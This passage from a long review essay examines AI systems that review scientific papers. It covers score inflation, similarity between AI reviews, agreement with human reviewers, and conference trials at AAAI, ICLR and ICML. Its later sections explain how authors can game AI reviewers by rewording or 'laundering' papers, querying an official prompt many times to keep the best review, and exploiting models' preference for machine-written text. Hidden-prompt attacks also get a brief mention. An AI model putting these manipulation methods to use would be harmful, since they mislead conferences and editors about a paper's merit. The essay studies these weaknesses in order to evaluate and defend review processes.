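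The simulated reviews are more than twice as long, which gives a phrase more chances to appear, but that can't explain a difference of 13.3% or 21.7% against 0.8%. The heavy repetition comes mainly from giving one model the same instructions over and over. When many reviewers use AI in their own ways, most of it goes away. This suggests that a conference could reduce the hivemind effect by varying its models and instructions, though Baumann and colleagues did not test that.

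### Similar words and similar judgements

In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) split reviews into individual claims to capture what each review argues more closely than an embedding of the whole text can. They dropped claims that only restate the paper and kept evaluations, suggestions and questions. For each remaining claim, they searched three AI reviews of the same paper for the closest match. They compared only reviews with the same overall score, and compared AI reviews only with reviews by other models, so neither a shared verdict nor one model's habits could produce the matches.

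Claims in AI reviews had closer matches than claims in human reviews, and having a model polish a human review made little difference. Duarte and colleagues built a detector that combines these matches with features of the writing, and it misclassified fewer than 3.5% of polished human reviews as fully AI-written. So different AI models seem to make many of the same points about a paper, while people contribute more points of their own. The method still uses embeddings to decide when two claims match, but it is less likely to confuse similar tone with similar opinion when it compares single claims than when it compares whole reviews.

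Saha and colleagues compared key ideas in a similar way. They tested a classifier based only on how closely a review's ideas matched those in a reference set of AI reviews. It caught 98.8% of the reviews that a model had written from a basic request, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the human ones. Some of the same models wrote both the reference reviews and the AI reviews being tested, which makes matches more likely than they would be in practice.

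Similarity between reviews is not always a fault. If a paper has a serious flaw, every reviewer should mention it, and human reviews may differ partly because some people missed it. None of these studies counted how many valid new points a second AI review adds compared with a second human one, which is what a conference needs to know. Combining AI reviewers improved results in the tests with planted errors. This is only a partial answer, but it shows that similar AI reviews can still differ in useful ways.

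### AI scores run high

In the simulation, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, both well above the ICLR reviewers' 4.3, despite the instruction to keep very high standards.

Models differ in how generously they score papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from three earlier conferences. On average, Llama-3.3-70B scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points lower. ICLR had accepted three quarters of those papers, whereas the 60 papers in the simulation were a random sample. AI reviewers overrate weak papers most, so GPT-5.4 might score a typical set of submissions more generously.

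Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found the largest inflation, 3 to 5 points, in nine models with downloadable weights. The models' scores were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on average for papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 for papers rated 7 or higher. The models' average scores were all between about 7.6 and 9.0, so a program that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce much the same errors. The small errors on highly rated papers therefore don't show that the models judge good papers well.

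If AI reviewers scored every paper too high by the same amount, a conference could correct for it by raising its acceptance threshold, and AUC wouldn't change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Bunched scores are harder to fix, because if nearly every paper gets an 8, the scores can't distinguish between them.

### Agreement between scores

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the simulation, the correlation between AI scores and individual human scores was 0.15. Baumann and colleagues reasonably call this weak, but the human reviewers of the same papers agreed with one another no better, at 0.14. Across the whole conference, the correlation between human reviewers was 0.18. The correlation with human reviewers was 0.12 for Claude and 0.26 for GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 agreed with a typical reviewer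 at least as well as another reviewer did.

GPT and Claude agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.49. If they agreed only because both pick up whatever human reviewers agree on, their correlation would be about 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.17. The sample has only 60 papers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66, and the numbers behind the 0.17 estimate are rough too. Still, the two models probably share something that human reviewers don't. The correlations don't show whether this is a common bias, which a second AI review would repeat rather than cancel, or a real quality of the papers that people judge inconsistently.

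The human scores in this comparison were given before authors replied to the reviews, and reviewers usually agree more after the discussion that follows. This probably explains much of the difference from the results in *Tech Overview*, where Jiang and Ng describe a free reviewing tool. For ICLR 2025 papers, they report a correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers and 0.42 between their tool and one human reviewer. They had fitted the tool's scoring formula to human scores on 150 other papers from the same conference, an advantage that general-purpose models don't have.

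Studies that compare AI scores with the average of several human scores get higher correlations, because averaging removes some of the noise. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.26 with single reviewers corresponds to about 0.4 with an average of four. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports correlations with average human scores on 50 ICLR papers that range from about zero for one model to 0.62 for another. We can therefore infer very little about one AI reviewer from a result for another.

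### Predicting acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well the scores in the real ICLR reviews separate accepted papers from rejected ones. They averaged each paper's scores from AI-written reviews and from the other reviews, which they call human, and calculated the AUC for each:

| Papers | Human scores | AI scores | All scores together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind (8,015) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
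| At least two reviews of each kind (1,850) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

The researchers take the first row as evidence that human ratings are more informative, and describe the difference as a practical drawback of relying on similar AI reviewers. Only the first row's figures for human and AI scores are in the study's main text; the rest are in an appendix.

The reviewers' scores helped determine the decisions they are supposed to predict, so they could predict acceptance well even if they contained no information about the papers. Suppose four reviewers score every paper at random, and the area chair accepts the top 39% by average score, matching ICLR's acceptance rate among papers that got a decision. Any one reviewer's scores would then predict acceptance with an AUC of about 0.73. The average of the other three would reach about 0.92, and the average of all four would reach 1.

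A typical paper in the first row had about four reviews, one of them by AI, so the comparison is mostly between one AI score and the average of three human scores. Random scores split this way would also produce a gap in the same direction. With two random scores on each side, both averages would have an AUC of about 0.84. The second row is closest to that even split, and its actual gap is 0.047, compared with 0.112 in the first row.

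The rest of the gap may exist because people judge papers better than AI does, or because area chairs gave AI reviews less weight. ICLR ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written, so they could consider this when judging review quality. If area chairs discounted those reviews, AI scores would have predicted acceptance less well, however good the scores were.

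In the last column, adding the AI scores to the human ones raised the AUC from 0.822 to 0.884. The AI scores may contain information that the human scores lack, but they also counted towards the acceptance decisions, because the AI-written reviews were official reviews. In the example with random scores, adding the fourth score also improves the prediction. Testing whether AI scores are informative requires scores that the area chairs never saw.

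Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a reviewing tool he works on, on 300 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them rejected. He registered his hypotheses before comparing any score with an outcome. With a small model, AIPR's scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82. On 100 of the papers, a larger model reached 0.87. The larger model still reached 0.80 when a one-paragraph request replaced AIPR's detailed instructions, so most of the predictive power came from the model itself.

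A third of the accepted papers in his sample were oral presentations, ICLR's highest tier, which should be the easiest to tell from rejected papers. Leaving them out changes little. His results by score band imply an AUC of about 0.79 for posters alone against rejected papers, compared with 0.81 for all accepted papers by the same rough method. Jiang and Ng's tool did less well on ICLR 2025, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for a single human score. They warn that the human score had an advantage because it fed into the decision.

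AI scores produced outside the review process can therefore predict ICLR's decisions well, and better than the AI-written reviews submitted within it did. The reviewers who submitted AI reviews may have used weaker models or less careful prompts. Georgantas recommends using his scores only to flag weak papers for a second look. ICLR had rejected 53 of the 59 papers in the lowest score band and 15 of the 84 in the highest, so a high score predicts acceptance less reliably than a low score predicts rejection. He did not test whether authors could raise the scores by rewording their papers.

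### An earlier study of real decisions

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews involved AI, at a time when the models were much weaker. They ran the detector GPTZero on 28,028 reviews and subtracted its false-alarm rate on reviews from before ChatGPT. Almost half of all submissions received at least one AI-assisted review. The estimate covers any AI assistance GPTZero detected, so it isn't comparable with Pangram's 21% for fully AI-written reviews in 2026.

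They first compared reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers could not explain differences in scores. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average. When the scores of an AI-assisted and a human review differed, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher overall, and 4.9 points higher among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6. Without an AI-assisted review, 73.6% of those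 borderline papers were accepted.

The design deliberately does not hold the remaining score fixed, so it measures the effect of having an AI-assisted reviewer instead of an unassisted one, including any difference in generosity. It doesn't account for which reviewers chose to use AI. Busy or less expert reviewers may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI, and they might have given the same scores without it.

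Emi reports that in 2026, too, the more AI text Pangram found in a review, the higher the score. He infers that reviewers are letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. The average difference of only 0.14 in 2024 suggests that this was not yet common. In the simulation, models working alone scored papers 1.8 to 3 points higher than people did. If the models available in 2024 scored papers similarly high, and many AI-assisted reviewers had simply copied those scores, the average difference should have been much larger.

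## Conference trials and blind comparisons with human reviews

Reviewers in the ICLR 2024 study chose whether to use AI. In several other trials, conference organisers supplied the AI and recorded the results. Researchers have also asked experts to compare AI and human reviews without telling them which was which. Most results favour the AI reviews, but almost all concern papers whose authors had little reason to write for an AI reader.

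### One AI review for every AAAI paper

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of opinions about it. The AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews and had no score or recommendation. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers went on to a second round of review.

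The system was far more elaborate than the AI reviewer in the laundering experiment. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper in five stages, covering its main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for claims that the paper did not support, and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. The extra stages seem to help, since the full system caught 64% of planted errors in a test, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

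Authors and committee members then rated individual reviews by saying how far they agreed with statements about them, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The team received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. The researchers give the size of the difference for eight of them, with a minus sign where AI reviews did worse:

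| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors in the paper | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
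| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Biswas and colleagues say that people preferred the AI reviews on the six criteria, but respondents rated one review at a time instead of choosing between two, and they knew which ones an AI had written. Some may have held the AI to a lower standard, since 55.6% said that the AI review showed abilities beyond what they had expected. The survey was also voluntary, and authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, which cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

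The mix of respondents is another problem. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and the overall averages pool all respondents. If authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, the pooled averages would favour AI reviews by 0.18 points, or 0.5 × (0.654 − 0.286), even if each group thought the two kinds of review equally good. That is too little to explain the largest advantages, and the researchers report that authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But the same effect could hide some of the AI reviews' faults, because harsh authors would agree more readily that a review contained errors, and most of their responses were about human reviews.

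Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. This fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that most comments about a paper as a whole come from human reviewers. The team checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the AI reviews and found no invented references and only one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

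AAAI's AI reviewer gave no scores, which made it an unattractive target for manipulation. The organisers kept its prompts secret, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) said that authors could not try the system before submitting. On hidden prompts and similar attacks, AAAI said it had tested the system against known ones, but it gave no results. A laundered paper, however, contains no hidden instructions to detect. An author could also have reworded a paper to suit another model, since wording that improves one AI reviewer's assessment often has some effect on others.

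Neither the survey nor the planted-error test covered such rewording, though some respondents warned that authors might optimise papers for the AI's preferences instead of scientific quality. A flattering AI review could have helped an author only by influencing the people who read it, and 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### AI help for human reviewers

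The ICLR 2025 trial used AI to improve human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and read each review alongside the paper. It suggested ways to make vague comments more specific, pointed out where the paper already answered a question, and prompted reviewers to rephrase unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms and had no access to the scores. The team randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, so the trial provides much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey.

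Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, who received none. This gap of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the effect. It leaves out 3,521 reviews that the team had selected for feedback but that received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if nobody revised any of those, 22.4% of all the selected reviews changed. That is still a large effect, at least 13 points above the control group.

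Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result is good evidence that adopting the suggestions improves a review, but it doesn't show how much the average review improved. Reviews that changed after feedback grew by 80 words on average, but across all reviews selected for feedback, the average growth was only 14 words more than in the control group.

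Thakkar and colleagues found that the feedback had no significant effect on acceptance. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. With about 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the true difference could be from slightly below zero to about 3 points, so a modest effect is possible. Authors also had almost nothing to exploit in this trial, because only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the feedback.

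ICML ran a randomised trial in 2026 that compared two policies on AI use. One barred reviewers from using LLMs, and the other let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. Dudík and his colleagues found almost no difference in outcomes. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated their quality 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

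Some reviewers ignored the ban, which would make any effect look smaller. But in a survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM, compared with 22.5% under the ban, so AI use still differed greatly between the two groups. The result contrasts with the ICLR 2024 study, in which papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 points higher. The lenient reviewers at ICLR 2024 may have been lenient even without AI, or the difference may be because they let the AI judge the paper, which ICML's permissive policy did not allow.

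Two more experiments from 2026 don't seem to have published results yet. In the first, NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper: no AI, an LLM with little guidance on how to use it, or an LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition, which removes a weakness of the AAAI survey. The system also records everything reviewers ask the LLM, so the researchers should be able to see whether reviewers use it to check their own criticisms or to get new ones.

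The second experiment took place at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. EMNLP 2026 gave authors AI-generated feedback, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study that uses a voluntary, anonymous survey to compare how useful and accurate different AI tools' reviews are. Neither experiment's published design includes authors who try to influence the AI.

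### Claude against well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The two Harvard researchers used papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays experts to review drafts by university faculty before journal submission. It had collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers since 2019. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. These reviews were probably much better than the typical conference review, which makes the comparison demanding for the AI.

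Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the paper and the human reviewers' guidelines, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, judged the reviews. For each paper, it first decided which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing or sources, so that it would not mark down a review for ignoring figures in a paper that had none. It then ranked the AI and human reviews against each other, overall and by area, and rated each one.

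GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals, who saw ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred it 87% of the time, according to Inside Higher Ed. King and Worthington report preference rates for the AI review of between 87% and 100% in all their rankings, overall and in each area.

The 87% is probably a share of individual judgements, since a share of ten pairs would be a multiple of 10%. If all three editors judged all ten pairs, they made 30 judgements, and 26 out of 30 is 86.7%. Thirty independent judgements would put the true rate between about 70% and 95%. But these were three opinions on the same ten pairs, so the sample is effectively closer to ten, and the range would be more like 60% to 98%. Even the low end favours the AI, though not overwhelmingly.

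The AI judge's preference for the AI review in every case is harder to interpret. The judge may be more consistent than the editors, who will sometimes pick the worse review by mistake. It may also have preferences similar to the AI reviewer's. King and Worthington note that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models, and they tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. This controls well for wording but doesn't change which points a review makes. Duarte and colleagues found that different AI models make many of the same points about a paper. GPT-5.5 might therefore rank Claude's review higher because it contains the criticisms GPT-5.5 would have made, and using a judge from another company does not rule this out.

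The editors are a better check on shared taste, but they could still have recognised AI reviews by their style, since experienced editors had read plenty of AI prose by 2026. It isn't clear which way this would have pushed their judgements, because people at AAAI rated AI reviews highly even though they knew AI had written them. Asking the editors to guess the source of each review would show how blind the comparison was.

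Length could matter too. Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people evaluating peer reviews were highly susceptible to length bias. The rapidPeer guidelines called for comprehensive reviews of at least one and a half to two pages, and an LLM can cover every part of a paper without getting tired. A fuller review deserves some credit, because more good suggestions help an author improve a draft. Only a comparison between reviews of equal length would separate that benefit from a bias towards long texts.

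King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They report that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and had a rate of incorrect claims about a third that of the human reviews. Respondents to the AAAI survey, however, thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors. The results may differ because the Harvard study used a newer model and different kinds of papers, and because it measured errors as a share of claims. An AI review that makes more claims can contain as many errors as a human review despite a lower error rate. For example, a hypothetical human review with ten claims and a 9% error rate would contain 0.9 errors on average, as would an AI review with 30 claims and a 3% error rate.

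A review can also miss many errors and still be better than a human's. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote these reviews, caught only 52 of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers.

Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the study provocative and interesting but says it does not substantiate its headline claims. He also worries that whoever writes a journal's reviewing prompt could lock in the views that dominate the discipline at the time. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, but argues that decisions about what to publish still need an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

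Turner's distinction fits the design. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers should help the author and not focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews improved papers or would improve decisions about which papers to publish.

### Other comparisons

King and Worthington cite two medical-journal studies that seem to disagree. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews an AI had written. They gave the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher marks than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

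Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. The first compared the substance and range of the points, and the second collected ratings of quality. An AI review can earn high ratings for being clear, polite and well organised, yet cover a narrower range of points than the human reviewers do. That would also fit the evidence that AI reviews resemble one another. The difference in results could equally come from the models or the journals, and two editors' ratings of 40 manuscripts are a fairly small sample.

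Carnegie Mellon University's benchmark, PeerReview Bench, compares AI reviews with the best human review of each paper, which is a harder test than a comparison with a single reviewer. Expert scientists judged each point in the reviews separately. On the full review, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. If a paper had three human reviewers and the AI were exactly as good as each of them, it would come first a quarter of the time, leaving out ties. By that standard GPT-5.2 is better than a typical reviewer, but at least one person still did better on about half of the papers, and a conference that replaced all its human reviewers would lose those better reviews.

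The benchmark also helps explain why people at AAAI could find AI reviews both thorough and annoying. CMU compared its own reviewing tool with two others by precision, the share of a review's points that meet the benchmark's standard:

| Tool | Points per paper | Precision | Good points | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
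| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The last two columns are rough estimates, since each is the product of two averages. OpenAIReview makes more than twice as many good points as CMU's tool, but the reader has to sift out about eight others. An author with a week to revise might accept that, but an area chair with dozens of papers would probably prefer CMU's shorter list. CMU designed both the benchmark and the winning tool, so the benchmark may favour what its designers value in a review.

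### Why a helpful reviewer can still be easy to fool

These results are consistent with the rewording experiments. In the quality comparisons, different reviewers assess the same version of a paper, so the comparisons don't test whether rewording it changes a reviewer's score, as the rewording experiments do. An AI reviewer could make ten valuable suggestions about each version of a paper and still score the reworded one a point higher. An author or editor would be right to find both reviews more helpful than a person's, but wouldn't notice the scoring problem without seeing both versions and both scores.

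Comments are also easier to check than scores, which contain no specific claim to verify. If a reviewer says a proof fails at the third step, the author can look at that step and ignore the comment if it is wrong. A reviewer that makes many good comments and some bad ones is therefore useful to an author trying to improve a paper. But if the reviewer's score decides whether a conference accepts the paper, its mistakes are harder to discard, and authors have a reason to cause them.

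Teo and colleagues found that authors who used their AI reviewer considered it beneficial, and that its scores agreed well with human scores. It was still vulnerable when the team deliberately manipulated submissions. Because these findings come from the same system, they are more direct evidence that a useful AI reviewer can be fooled than a comparison between separate studies, which usually involve different models and instructions.

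Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews at all. They see the AAAI results as consistent with this position because respondents treated AI and human reviews as complementary, but AAAI's system produced nearly 23,000 reviews that most respondents found useful. Their condition on manipulation concerns only scores, so reviews without scores can't fail it. The AAAI pilot therefore counts against the broadest version of their claim, but not against their objection to AI scores.

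Removing the score does not fully prevent manipulation. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, rewording a paper also made the text of its review more favourable. A committee member who read only that text could still form a better opinion of the paper.

Neither the conference trials with published results nor the Harvard comparison tested what happens when authors try to influence the AI. Authors at AAAI knew that an AI would review their papers, so a few may have tried, but the researchers did not measure this. Authors in the Harvard study had submitted their drafts for human experts to read, in some cases years before ChatGPT existed. The high ratings are therefore for AI reviews of papers written for human readers. These studies give no evidence on whether the reviews would remain as helpful if authors began to write for the AI.

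### Dropping routine human reviews

King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews. According to Inside Higher Ed, the author would submit the paper with an AI review generated using the journal's official prompt and a response to that review. The editor could then run another AI review with private prompts and would ask for a human review only if it seemed necessary. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half.

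This could help honest authors a lot. They would get a detailed review at once, fix what they could and explain the rest, and the editor would see the whole exchange. The editor would still decide, so this is less radical than letting an AI score determine acceptance.

But it would give authors the access that AAAI withheld. An author with the official prompt could test one wording after another and keep the version that got the best review, much as the search systems in the rewording experiments did.

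An author might get a better review without changing the paper. Suppose the official review includes a score whose standard deviation from run to run is 0.5 points, as assumed earlier for the laundering experiment. The highest of ten scores would then be about 0.77 points above the average, because the best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds the average gain from laundering. If the official review had no score, the author could still submit the most favourable of ten reviews. The journal could prevent this by generating the official review itself, but the author could still practise with the prompt beforehand.

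The editor's private prompts would help, since an author could not test a paper against them directly. The author would probably keep some advantage, because part of the gain from rewording a paper carries over even to other models. More of the gain might carry over to a private prompt run on the same model as the official one.

The decision to call in a human reviewer is the weakest part of the arrangement. An editor would most naturally do this when the AI reviews disagree or raise serious doubts. A paper successfully tuned for AI reviewers would get consistent, favourable reviews, so it would be one of the least likely to reach a human reviewer. The editor could still spot the problem by reading the paper closely, but that would use much of the time the option is meant to save.

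King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push papers, and science as a whole, towards similar arguments and conclusions. Baumann and colleagues have a similar concern about losing the range of expert opinion. King also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science. King and Worthington's evidence supports offering authors an AI review before submission, which is the setting they studied. ICML did something similar in January 2026, when it gave authors automated feedback on about 4,500 papers before the deadline and kept that feedback hidden from reviewers and area chairs.

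## Why an automated reviewer can be gamed

The rewriting experiments measured how much AI review scores rise when a paper's wording changes. They don't show why the scores rise, or whether human reviewers and newer models would be harder to fool. Most of the theory on these questions predates AI reviewing, and experiments have tested only parts of it.

### Versions that experts would rate alike

Li, Zhang and colleagues, who reworded only abstracts, begin by formally describing what the author is doing. An author can write up the same study in many ways. Experts would rate some of those versions alike, because the methods and results are the same, but an AI reviewer may give them different scores. An author who can find out the scores submits the highest-scoring version.

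In symbols, V(x) is the value that a consensus of careful experts would put on manuscript x, and f(x) is the AI reviewer's score. Starting from a draft x₀, the author may use any version x whose expert value stays within a small tolerance ε:

|V(x) − V(x₀)| ≤ ε

The text must also read like ordinary scientific writing, so that it doesn't look tampered with. The author picks the version with the highest f(x) among those that meet both conditions. The researchers call the underlying weakness a sensitivity mismatch, because f varies where V barely changes.

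Suppose, as an invented example, that ε is 0.2 and a paper exists in three versions:

| Version | Expert value V | AI score f | AI error f − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Plainer abstract | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Bolder abstract | 4.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

The author submits the bolder version, which the AI reviewer scores 1.1 points higher. Experts would like it slightly less, so V falls by 0.1, but the AI reviewer's error grows by 1.2. If the reviewer overrated every version by the same amount, the author would have nothing to exploit.

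The example also shows why good agreement with human scores offers little protection. Agreement studies average the AI's scoring errors over papers that mostly weren't written for an AI reader, while this author is looking for a version of the paper that the AI misjudges by an unusually large amount.

Experiments have confirmed that the score f varies between versions of a paper. The evidence that the paper's merit V stays the same is weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't ask any experts, Kaneko's readers judged whether the meaning had changed but not the merit, and the judges recruited by Zhao and colleagues usually preferred the revised paper. The tolerance ε is also a problem, because the researchers say it represents the noise in human peer review, which is large. If ε were as big as a typical disagreement between two reviewers, a version that was a full point better could count as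 equal to the original. Nobody has measured how many authors search for the highest-scoring version in practice.

### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of this, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An AI score may track a paper's quality well enough until authors start choosing their wording to raise it.

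Computer scientists study a version of this problem as strategic classification, in which people know a decision rule and adapt to it. If a lender favours applicants with few credit cards, some applicants will cancel cards without becoming better at repaying loans. Such a rule can still work if faking the signal costs more than a favourable decision is worth, or if real improvement is the cheapest way to satisfy the rule. An AI score is unlikely to meet either condition, because rewording an abstract costs about a dollar, far less than most new experiments.

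Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, uses a related idea from economics, the principal-agent problem. A conference cares about scientific quality but can only reward signs of it, so authors move effort towards those signs and away from valuable work that earns no reward, such as developing better theory. Hullman concludes that any AI reviewer can be gamed, and criticises Baumann and colleagues for making resistance to gaming a condition. The two positions are closer than they look, since the condition covers only trivial manipulation. Hullman's argument is also theoretical and does not include a measurement of the predicted shift in effort.

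### Fixed, cheap and repeatable

An author has few chances to test what will please a human reviewer. The organisers choose the reviewers, the author doesn't learn who they were, and a submission to ICLR gets about four reviews after a long wait. If a reworded paper gets a 6 from a new reviewer after the old version got a 4, the wording may not be the reason, because two reviewers of the same paper often disagree by that much.

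An AI reviewer doesn't change between reviews, so wording that worked once will probably work again. It is also easy to query many times. The standard search by Li, Zhang and colleagues used 120 trial reviews per paper. An author would need 30 submissions, at four reviews each, to get 120 human reviews.

Repeated reviews also let the author average out the noise. Suppose one version really is half a point better and a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5. With one review of each version, the better one scores higher about 76% of the time. With six reviews of each, its average score is higher about 96% of the time.

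Chen and colleagues confirmed that repeated tries help, since rewording raised scores far more after ten tries than after one. But no experiment has given authors 120 attempts to sway the same human reviewer. Some of the difference between human and AI reviewers may therefore come from how many times authors can try, and a human who scored every version might be easy to exploit too.

### A shared liking for machine-written text

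Laundering may also work because LLMs favour text written by LLMs. According to the summary in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own output and favoured it, and that models better at recognising it favoured it more strongly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early tests like this one did not separate bias from real differences in quality. A strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better.

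Newer results are mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found the bias when models graded against fixed criteria, especially for outputs the grading model identified as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic cues and found that the bias was no longer significant after controlling for quality and for how harshly each model graded.

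The most relevant evidence on scientific abstracts comes from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a reanalysis of an experiment in which five models each wrote descriptions of the same items, including research papers, and then chose between a model's version and a person's. The models chose the machine-written abstract 60.5% of the time when it was their own and 61.5% of the time when another model had written it. The design would probably have detected a preference of five percentage points for a model's own text, but not one of two or three. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones might behave differently.

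If models favour machine-written text in general, an author can write one version for all of them. If each favours only its own text, the author has to guess which model the conference uses.

In the simulated conference of Li, Gu and colleagues, AI reviewers from several model families scored LLM-written papers above human-written ones. The team then picked 15 pairs with an especially large gap and showed them to people, who preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM-written one in 33.3%. AI reviewers are more likely to be wrong about such extreme pairs, so these figures don't measure how often people and AI reviewers disagree overall.

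Real reviews give less support to the idea that LLMs favour LLM-assisted papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. In the ICLR data, LLM-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers accounted for paper quality, because LLM-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak. People took part in many of these reviews, so the result doesn't rule out a bias in a model working alone.

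Self-preference might also explain why laundering raised GPT reviewers' scores more than Claude's, but this can't be confirmed because only GPT models did the rewriting. The transfer tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that some models raise their scores more readily. When abstracts tuned for one company's model went to the other's, the size of the successful gains depended on the reviewing model, and Gemini gave larger gains than GPT. A proper test of self-preference would have GPT and Claude each rewrite the same papers and each review both sets.

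### Algorithmic monoculture

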